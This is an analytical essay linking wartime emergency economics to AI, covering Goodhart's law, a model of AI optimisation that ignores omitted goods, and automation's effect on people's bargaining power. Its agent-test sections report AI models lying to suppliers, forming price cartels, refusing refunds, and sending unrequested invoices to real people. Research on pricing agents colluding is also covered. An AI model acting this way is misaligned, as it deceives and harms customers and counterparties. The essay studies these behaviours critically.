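The Soviet government abolished the State Defence Committee two days after Japan surrendered, and it had already restored holidays and stopped compulsory overtime. But it kept the penalties for leaving a job, and in the late 1940s courts still convicted hundreds of thousands of people a year under the 1940 decree. The decree's survival shows that the end of a war may do little to end powers a government wanted anyway. It is not a clear case of the ratchet, because Stalin issued the decree a year before Germany invaded.

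Drought ruined the 1946 Soviet harvest. The state continued to take grain from the collective farms, exported some of it and held large reserves. That autumn it raised the price of rationed food and took rations away from more than 25 million people, mostly in the countryside. Estimates of deaths in the famine that followed range from about one million to two million. The economist Michael Ellman argued in 2000 that the state could have saved most of the victims by releasing grain from its stocks. Some historians put more weight on the drought and war damage, though they still have to explain why the government kept exporting food in peacetime.

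The Soviet government ended rationing in December 1947, mainly to return to ordinary trade and show that the country was recovering. Peasants could not vote the government out over the famine, which newspapers did not report.

### What made an ending possible

Surrender showed people in every country that the fighting was over. Ministers could no longer say that the army needed people's butter to beat Germany, and families wanted their soldiers home. But under the British registration act, the emergency ended only when the government declared it over, so Willcock could still lose his case six years after the surrender.

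An expiry date on an emergency power means that officials have to win support to keep it, rather than critics having to win support to end it. This works only if the legislature can refuse to renew the power. Hitler's Enabling Act of 1933, which let his cabinet make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. The Reichstag, which by then contained only his supporters, renewed it in 1937 and 1939. He extended it by decree in 1943, and it lasted until the Allies occupied Germany.

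Elections and organised pressure also did much to end the emergency powers. American businesses wanted to set their own prices, British households were tired of queuing, and both could threaten politicians with the loss of office. But they did not always want the same things. Businesses gained from the end of price control sooner than shoppers did, and the groups that press hardest to end controls may not be the ones who have sacrificed most.

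An objective with no observable end lacks the first of these conditions. Nobody could say what would count as final victory in the Cold War, and the United States restored conscription in 1948, a year after letting it lapse. According to FEE, military spending averaged 7.7 per cent of national product in the four decades after 1950. That was far below the 42 per cent of 1944, so defence never again overrode most other goals, and outside the Korean War Americans did not return to an economy run largely by government order. The other conditions could still end an emergency power. Congress let conscription expire in 1973, long before the Cold War ended, after the war in Vietnam had made it deeply unpopular.

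## What happens when an AI optimises a goal that leaves things out

The American officials who set their aircraft goals in numbers of planes had run into a problem now named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975, while advising the Bank of England on money supply targets, Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government uses it to control something. People now use "Goodhart's law" more broadly to mean that a measure becomes a worse guide once people have a reason to raise it.

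David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four versions of Goodhart's law in 2018. First, choosing whatever scores highest partly selects for luck and measurement error. Second, a relationship that holds over an ordinary range can fail at the extremes, as happened when British ministries treated hours worked as a guide to output. Third, a measure is sometimes correlated with what people want but doesn't cause it, so raising the measure achieves nothing. Fourth, people who know the measure can game it, as American agencies did by giving nearly every order the top priority rating.

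### A model of omitted goods

Goodhart's law doesn't specify how much harm a bad measure can do. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), the computer scientists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out conditions under which the harm has no limit. They first presented the result in 2020.

The model has one person, who cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. All the features draw on the same limited resources, and each has a lowest possible level. The person can change the world only through an AI system, and scores the system on only some of the features. The system changes the world step by step, and in the long run it gets as close as possible to the highest score the resources allow.

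Suppose some unscored feature is still above its minimum. The system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a scored feature, so it has not yet reached the highest possible score. It can therefore settle only where every unscored feature is at its minimum. This happens even if the system is not hostile to those features, because leaving resources in them does not raise its score.

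Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this need not be a bad result, since the scored gains might be worth the loss. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which it must be bad. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unscored feature must be able to fall far enough. The system will then eventually push the person's welfare below any given level, however low. This holds whichever features the person scores, as long as the score omits at least one.

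Suppose the owner of a delivery company cares equally about speed and safety and measures both in points. The resources needed for each equal the square of its points, so 6 points of speed take 36 units and 8 points of safety take 64. The company has 100 units. An AI system runs the company, and the owner scores it only on speed.

| Speed | Safety | Total value to the owner | Safety lost per extra point of speed |
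|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 | 0.3 |
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 0.8 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 1.0 |
| 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 | 1.3 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | none left to lose |

At first the owner gains, because giving up a little safety adds a lot of speed. Anyone who saw only these early results would think the score was a good one. Past 7.1 points, each extra point of speed removes more than a point of safety, but the score keeps rising, so the system keeps going. It ends with no safety and a lower total than it started with.

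The result depends heavily on the lower limit. If a law required at least 6 points of safety, the same system with the same score would stop at 8 points of speed, and the owner would end up with 14. A side constraint can make a bad score fairly harmless if it covers the right thing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so they score the system on revenue and engagement. As the system optimises those two, total value rises, levels off and then falls quickly. The same eventually happens with any other pair of the four.

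### Changing the score in time

One remedy is to make the system hold every unscored feature constant, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. But in the delivery example the company starts with all its resources in use, so a system that could not change safety could not increase speed either. If the company started with 2.8 points of speed, 6 of safety and more than half its resources idle, the system could raise speed to 8 without reducing safety. The United States was in a similar position in 1940, when it could expand arms production partly by using idle factories and unemployed workers. The remedy is hard to apply because the designer has to keep the system from affecting many things that nobody has listed, which is close to the original problem.

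Another remedy is to keep changing the score. At regular intervals, the person rewards whatever is now most worth increasing for the resources it takes. The delivery company's owner would reward speed until it reached about 7 points, then stop the system or change the score. This works only if the system does not waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to respond, and does not interfere with their ability to change the score. A wasteful system could wreck safety for a tiny gain in speed before the owner could react, so if the system might be wasteful, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

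Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two remedies gives the best possible result. At each step, the person scores the features that provide the most and the least value for the resources they use, and the system leaves everything else unchanged. But this result depends on the assumptions behind both remedies, and they accept that each set would be hard to satisfy in practice.

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI found the same rise and fall in real systems. They trained language models to do well on a learned score that imitated human ratings, and used a separate, larger scoring system to stand in for what people wanted. As training went on, the learned score kept rising, while the larger system's score rose at first and then fell.

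A score can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines a score that correctly gives a large reward for the real goal but adds a small one for a step on the way to it. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1,000 points, but the system must then wait 1,000 periods before trying again, so it averages about one point per period. If the score also gives 50 points for each period spent at the intermediate step, the system earns the most by staying there and never reaching the goal. Similarly, a government that valued weapons for their own sake, even slightly, might keep making them when it could end the war.

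### AI agents told to make money

The system in these theories responds only to its score. Today's AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and work through long tasks, also have habits from training, such as refusing to help with crimes. In several recent tests, agents had instructions to maximise profit, so the results show how well those habits hold up.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and a vending machine to run for one year in a simulated San Francisco. The agent finds suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles refund requests. It is told it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance", so honesty and refunds raise its score only if they bring in money. In the arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another, but each is scored separately.

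Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose price fixing in the arena. In other Andon Labs business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a price agreement that could pass as market stabilisation.

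Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. It broke 11 truces with its rivals, while a GPT model broke two and a Kimi model broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Over six runs, it refunded its customers $8.54.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers three newer models. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was visible to the model at the time or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5 lied by this definition when it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. The balances below are averages for agents running a machine alone.

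| AI model | Balance after a year | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for, but did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in every arena game |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
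| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

All five had the same goal, so the goal alone cannot explain why they behaved so differently. The most profitable was also honest, so deception was not necessary for a high score. But honesty did not guarantee a high score. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than the versions before it but earned less.

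The agents' conduct only partly fits the omitted-goods model. Several sacrificed honesty, which wasn't part of the score, but none pushed everything unscored to its minimum. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to get it to. The testers speculate that it avoided the offences that would be easiest to detect. Some agents also knew that no real people were involved. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund "since customers are part of the simulation anyway", so the results may exaggerate what it would do to real people.

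Another test had real victims. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents $300 each, a computer and a bank account, and told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 set up a service that checked software for faults and advertised it by email. When the email providers blocked its messages, it sent 50 invoices totalling $12,350 to people who had ordered nothing, because the payment company would deliver them. It considered whether this was too aggressive and decided that it was "a legitimate sales action". Grok 4.5 sent another $81 in invoices and repeatedly emailed job seekers, one of whom complained in public. The researchers stopped both agents after people complained, and cancelled the invoices.

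The seven agents sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers. Most of them spent more than half their time waiting, because they had told their software to pause. The harm therefore came from systems that were bad at the task. A more capable agent might have found honest customers, or ways of taking money that people were slower to notice.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, three newer models each ran five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. The test added rules that banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds and delivery within a day (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, while Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales and lost about $203 per business. Over such a short period, a profit score rewarded the agent that spent least, although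 the aim was to build a business that somebody would pay for.

### Prices that nobody agreed on

Researchers have also put AI agents in charge of prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the usual design. In each of 300 periods, a separate agent sets each firm's prices, then sees its rivals' prices and its own sales and earnings. The agents keep notes from one period to the next. Their instructions are to maximise long-run profit and do not mention cooperation. Researchers compare prices in the last 50 periods with the competitive price and the price a monopolist would charge.

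*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports a version of this experiment in which the competitive price was $1.473 and the monopoly price $1.925. Agents told simply to maximise profit charged $1.669 on average, about 43 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Telling them that someone would monitor their behaviour lowered the average only to $1.619, and fines from a supervising agent lowered it to $1.641. Adding an instruction to avoid collusion raised it to $1.90, though profits fell. Steering the model's reasoning directly lowered the price much further, to $1.494.

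A firm can increase collusion without asking for it. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), an automatic process rewrote the agents' instructions over several rounds to increase profit. The agents then kept prices high more consistently, including in markets they had not seen before. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that sellers in a simulated auction colluded much more when they could message each other. Oversight by a regulator reduced collusion, while pressure from an authority figure increased it.

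High prices do not prove a cartel. If two agents in a cartel both charge a high price and one undercuts the other, the second responds with price cuts that make undercutting unprofitable. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that agents may also charge too much because they have misread the market, and that this calls for a different remedy. Customers pay more in either case, and the score leaves out their losses. But a regulator who assumed a conspiracy could waste a long time looking for threats the agents never made.

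### People who carried out the orders

Wartime targets were as incomplete as these instructions, but governments relied on people to meet them. A foreman ordered to build more aircraft did not need a separate rule against letting the riveters fall to their deaths, because he already cared about that, or at least knew that everyone else did. People filled many such gaps without anyone having to anticipate them.

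People also noticed harm that the targets did not measure. Bevin warned about the seven-day week within two months, but the government took almost four more years to shorten hours in all its ordnance factories. That response was slow, but hours and output were also changing slowly. An AI agent can send thousands of emails in three days, so people would have to notice and respond much faster to keep the same degree of control.

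Some people objected openly. The Betteshanger miners went on strike, and Kreyssig forbade hospitals to send his wards to be killed. AI agents can refuse too, as Opus 5.5 did when it rejected collusion, but an agent's refusal depends on its training, and the next version may not refuse. Copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots, whereas at least a few of a thousand factory directors would probably notice what the others missed.

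The comparison does not always favour people. Most commanders of German prisoner-of-war camps forbade villagers to feed starving prisoners, so the values they applied in carrying out their orders made matters worse. Officials could also hide what they were doing for years. Developers can run an AI model through the same simulated year many times before they trust it with a business. Governments had no such way to test their plans for 1942.

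### Where the model does not fit the war

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, every good only uses up resources, so cutting one that the AI's goal leaves out always frees resources for the rest. Wartime food was different, because hungry workers produced fewer weapons. Suppose a government divides 100 units of resources between workers' food and steel, and weapons output is the product of the two amounts divided by 100. Output is zero with no food, 16 with 20 units of food, 25 with 50, and 21 with 70. A planner who cared only about weapons would therefore put half the resources into food.

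This protection stops once more food no longer adds to output. The workers might much prefer 70 units, but a planner scored on weapons would give them 50. People who make no weapons get no protection, because their food only uses up resources. The original model applies to them, and it describes the Soviet home front fairly well, but not Britain, where ministers had aims besides winning and kept pensioners fed.

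The model also describes harm from neglect, but much of the killing in the war was deliberate. A more complete score would not have saved Jewish lives, because Germany's leaders would have written it, and they wanted Jews dead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a single person whose welfare the system should serve, and leave combining several people's preferences to later work.

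## What would protect people whose labour is no longer needed

During the war, the people who could contribute nothing to victory were a minority. Most were children, invalids or old people, and many had relatives in the factories or the army whom the government needed and could not risk upsetting. If machines did most work, including policing and fighting, nearly everyone would have nothing to contribute, and few would have relatives whom the government needed.

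The explanations of the wartime record lead to different forecasts for an economy that no longer needs people's labour. If governments protect the people they need, protection should weaken as machines take over. If protection depends on wealth, a highly automated country should be able to look after everybody cheaply. If rights last where someone can refuse the government, much depends on whether people keep votes, property and organisations that don't depend on their jobs. If citizenship matters most, a country's own citizens could live well from its machines while foreigners got nothing. Hayek would have worried most about an endless race for growth or military strength.

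### How fast machines could multiply

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) assumes AI that can do any job a person can at a competitive cost, and argues that it could also operate robots. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in about six weeks. Factories could then produce their own workforce, which no economy has been able to do.

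Doubling the number of factories today would achieve little, because nobody would be available to staff the new ones. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Suppose instead that 100 machines can make 110 new ones a year without human help, while 10 wear out. If all the output is new machines, there are 200 after a year. If people take half of the output as houses and cars instead, there are 145 after one year and about 210 after two.

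A real economy needs many kinds of machine, which depend on one another. Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and figures for the equipment each industry holds. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries. Binder calculates how fast all these industries together could reproduce themselves, and finds that physical output could double about once a year, or every 20 months if half of it were reinvested.

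A more technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives growth rates under different assumptions. The table converts them into the number of years output would take to double. Each row adds an obstacle to those in the rows above.

| Obstacle added | Present operating hours | Day and night, with stops for maintenance | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
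| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Delays in delivery and construction | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume 40 to 50 per cent of output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns. The estimates assume no new technology beyond what automation requires. Better methods would speed up growth, while replacing fossil fuels at today's costs would bring doubling times closer to two years. Growth would start slowly, because today's economy makes very few robots and few machine tools. Binder thinks electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

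### Doubts about the estimate

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, expect the tasks that machines cannot yet do to limit output. If every step in making a car were automatic except the safety inspection, the number of inspectors would limit the number of cars. In their model, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. These forecasts rest partly on a list of past automated tasks that they got by questioning ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic".

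Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone could move to the remaining tasks. If those tasks took years of training, moving would be hard, and the people already trained would still be needed and might bargain as effectively as wartime coal miners. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect a period in which AI directs human manual workers, because robots take longer to build than software takes to copy. They roughly estimate that once robots can reproduce themselves, their number would at first double in about a year.

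Much of this disagreement is about when full automation will arrive, which Binder does not try to predict. Trammell and Korinek (2023) largely agree with Binder about what would follow. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, they review economic models and find that fully automating production would greatly speed up growth and reduce the share of income that goes to workers. Wages could still rise. For example, total wages would double if output grew 20-fold while labour's share fell from 60 per cent to 6. Wages could also fall, particularly if land and other natural resources became the main constraint.

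Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised two further doubts. One thought that factories for advanced chips might be too complex to double every year. Binder answered that chips would be a small part of the equipment required, but had not studied them in detail. Another asked who would buy so many goods, and a third reader replied that whoever controlled the machines could use the output in an arms race. An economy can produce mainly for a purpose other than household consumption, as Germany's did in 1943, when the country spent 70 per cent of its national income on the war. Fast growth might therefore not make most people richer.

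### Why governments might need their people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot function without their work. Automation would remove the need for that work, and Kulveit and colleagues think this would then weaken people's influence as voters and consumers.

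A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' earnings, for example, gains when they are healthy and educated, but one that lives on taxes from AI companies' profits gains much less. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order, or stand aside while others overthrow the government, so rulers have to avoid angering the families they come from. Rulers would not have to take such care if they controlled machines that did the same work. Kulveit and colleagues also fear that if AI systems draft and interpret the law, it could become too complicated for people to use in their own defence.

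Human officials could shield people from the Soviet labour decrees. Factory directors, for example, hid deserters from the police because they were short of workers. An AI system that kept the factory's records could report every absence, and if robots did the work, directors would no longer have this reason to hide people.

Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares this future with countries that depend on oil or minerals, where governments often neglect their people because they do not rely on them for income. Binder likewise writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate".

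In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably but lose their say over how the economy and the state are run. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. Amartya Sen argued that something similar happened in Bengal in 1943, when military spending pushed the price of rice beyond what labourers could pay, even though the harvest was only slightly below normal.

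The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts show societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, when people would notice what was happening, organise and fight over it. The wartime record gives this objection some support. In one case, A. Philip Randolph's 1941 threat to march on Washington, the protesters' power did not come from their labour. The threat worked even though employers had plenty of unemployed white workers to hire. Americans can still resist AI. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026) reports economists' warnings that a growing political backlash against data centres could choke off investment.

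Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI surveillance might let a government stop unrest before it becomes a threat. If so, resistance would have to succeed while people still staff the police and the army.

### What oil states do for citizens they hardly tax

Countries that live on natural resources offer the closest evidence, and their records vary widely. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per head a year, and both were ruled by autocrats who had taken power in the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Oman began exporting oil almost thirty years earlier, which accounts for some of the gap, but by 2010 Equatorial Guinea had been rich in oil for about fifteen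 years and most of its people were still very poor.

Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich autocrats provide welfare when they fear a revolt. Sultan Qaboos of Oman came to power during a Marxist-led rebellion and quickly expanded public services. This fits the broad version of the argument about power, since Omanis had no free elections but could credibly threaten the regime. Fear of revolt may protect people less in a future where machines can put down a rebellion.

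Norway is the best case for the institutional view. Its sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil income, holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti concluded in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies avoided this. A country that wanted to copy Norway would therefore probably need sound institutions before the new income arrived.

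In Qatar, foreigners make up more than four-fifths of the population and do nearly all the work in private companies. Citizens, whose labour the country needs much less, receive free health care and education and often a secure government job. For decades, foreign workers could not change jobs without their employer's permission. If protection depended on how much the country needed people's labour, roughly the reverse would be true. Citizenship explains the difference better, though it may also matter that foreigners have no vote and the government can deport them.

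All of these countries depend on their people to some extent. Oil provides only about 30 per cent of Norway's state revenue, and Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Oil states show that a government can treat its people well when it depends on them less, but not how it would treat them if it hardly depended on them at all.

### Whether abundance would be enough

The best argument for optimism is that protection could become very cheap. If people now consume four-fifths of output, an economy ten times as large could keep everyone at today's standard of living with 8 per cent of what it produced. Binder thinks the world could give every person the living standard of a wealthy American within about a decade of full automation.

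Competition between countries could make it harder to protect these people. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of two equal countries whose industries can grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first has about twice the other's output after two years. A government afraid of its rival would have a reason to hold down its people's consumption, much as Soviet leaders put the recovery of industry before households in 1943. Forethought's podcast discussion *When will AI transform the physical world?* considers whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage in such a race.

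But the pressure should fade as output grows. Suppose the country that has grown tenfold sets aside that 8 per cent and keeps the amount fixed while its industry keeps growing. By the same arithmetic, it would never fall more than 8 per cent behind an equal rival that gave its people nothing. The temptation to sacrifice people would be greatest at the start, when consumption still takes up most of output. People should also have more power then, because the economy would still need many of them.

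Even when a society can easily afford to protect people, someone has to be willing to do it. Ships were scarce in 1943, but the British Empire was rich enough to send Bengal much more grain than it did. Abundance would help people who had a claim to a share of it through income, law or politics, or whose welfare mattered to those in charge.

The right to vote could give people a claim to support that does not depend on their work. Rich democracies pay pensions to millions of people who will never work again, and politicians find it hard to cut them. This may be partly because today's workers expect to draw pensions themselves, so the example does not prove that voters could protect a whole population without jobs. However, people without jobs would then be a majority of voters, unlike pensioners today.

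If most income went to the owners of machines, people with shares or land could live on the returns, whether or not anyone needed their work. People who owned nothing would depend on taxes on property owners. Property also protects its owners only if officials enforce their rights. Many Japanese Americans, for example, lost farms and homes during the Second World War even though the courts stayed open.

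Votes and property held by people in one country would not automatically help people elsewhere. A worker in Bangladesh who lost a job to American machines could not vote for a larger share of American output. Which country people belong to could therefore matter even more than it did during the war, when the Allies at least needed foreign soldiers, sailors and miners.

### How large the AI build-out is

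Companies' spending on data centres is enormous, but it is a far smaller share of national income than the wartime mobilisation some people compare it to. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, calculates from official data that American businesses spent 2.5 per cent of GDP on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings in the third quarter of 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that AI infrastructure will take an average of about 3.6 per cent of GDP from 2025 to 2032. The figures for the war are shares of national income, which is a slightly different measure from GDP.

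| United States | Share |
|---|---|
| Computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings, 2009–24 average | 1.3% |
| The same, third quarter of 2026 | 2.5% |
| Projected AI build-out, 2025–32 average | 3.6% |
| War spending, 1940 | 2% |
| War spending, 1941 | 11% |
| War spending, 1943 | 42% |

Klein's figure includes computers that have nothing to do with AI. The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so researchers, including Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, have had to piece together its effect from several sources. Epoch AI, a research group, counts only computer spending above its earlier trend, then adds data-centre construction and networking equipment. Subtracting the earlier average from Klein's latest figure, a cruder version of that method, leaves 1.2 per cent of GDP.

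This is still a very large investment boom. Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to exceed the American canal, railway, electrification, highway and telecoms booms relative to the economy. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, computing equipment, software and data centres made up a third of all business investment in the third quarter of 2025, the highest share since 1947. Much of the equipment is imported, so the boom adds less to American production than the spending suggests. Soto and colleagues estimate that the boom contributed about 0.73 percentage points to annualised growth of 2.1 per cent in early 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

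Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that American consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8 per cent in the third quarter, while investment in computers grew at 37.4 per cent. Investment in housing fell at a rate of 3.3 per cent, which Rainey attributes to competition from data centres. That is possible, since both need builders and electrical equipment, but one quarter is weak evidence, and housing also depends heavily on interest rates.

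The build-out is also likely to make phones and personal computers more expensive, because their makers have to compete with data centres for memory chips. Klein reports that memory is in tight supply and that investment further up the supply chain is rising in response, but the competition is likely to continue until that investment produces more chips.

### Why scarcity works differently this time

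In 1942 the American government ordered car makers to stop building private cars, and Britain gave everyone the same number of points for tinned food. Today nobody has ordered phone makers to cut production or given each household a claim on memory chips. Data-centre companies pay more for the chips, and the poorest buyers drop out first. A family that goes without a phone gives up much less than a hungry wartime worker did, but nobody has asked it to share a sacrifice or promised that everyone will bear it equally.

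Private investors also decide how far the build-out goes. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on investment in 2025 and should exceed $800 billion in 2026, more than the cash their businesses bring in. They increasingly rely on lenders and outside investors, who can stop funding them if they no longer expect a profit. During the war, governments could keep raising money for weapons that would never earn anything.

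This makes the build-out easier to stop than a war in one respect. But it has no agreed end point, like a surrender, after which companies would be expected to give the chips back to phone makers. Higher prices should eventually lead to more chip factories, although AI companies may want their output too. If governments came to treat AI as a military race, they could keep paying for it after private investors had lost interest, with no obvious point at which to stop.

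The American economy still depends mainly on people. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70 per cent of GDP and labour's share of income at around 60 per cent, and labour's share has changed little in a century. Governments depend on people too. In 2022, taxes on company profits supplied only 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. If that share rose towards the 75 per cent that Saudi Arabia gets from oil, and governments still paid for schools, health care and pensions, the argument that people are protected because they are needed would look much weaker.
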